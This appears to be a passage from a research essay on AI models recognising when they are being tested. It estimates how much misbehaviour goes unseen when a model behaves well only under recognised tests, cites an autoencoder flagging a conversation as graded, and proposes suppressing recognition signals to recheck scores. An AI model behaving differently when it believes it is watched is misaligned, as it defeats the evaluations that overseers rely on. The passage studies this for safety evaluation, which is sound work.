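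How much this matters depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 0.1% of test runs, and only when it has not recognised the test. If it recognises a share $a$ of the tests, the rate among the unrecognised runs is

$$\frac{0.1\%}{1-a}$$

That is 0.2% if the model recognises half of the tests and 2% if it recognises 95%. Counting written mentions gives only a lower limit for $a$. OpenAI excluded the coding tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious problems, but the models may have recognised some of the remaining tasks as tests without writing it down.

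Internal readings might detect awareness of grading that a transcript doesn't show. In one simulated conversation, Mythos 5.1 supported a user who had become dependent on it and advised them to see a therapist. Neither the user nor the model had mentioned grading, but the autoencoder described the exchange as a "reward-model scoring example". The model might therefore have given good advice partly because it was being graded.

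Researchers could get more direct evidence by suppressing the internal signs of recognition and repeating the test. If misbehaviour becomes more common, the original score was probably too favourable, unless the suppression itself disrupted the model. If nothing changes, the score is more credible, provided the suppression removed all of the recognition, not just the part researchers had found and labelled.
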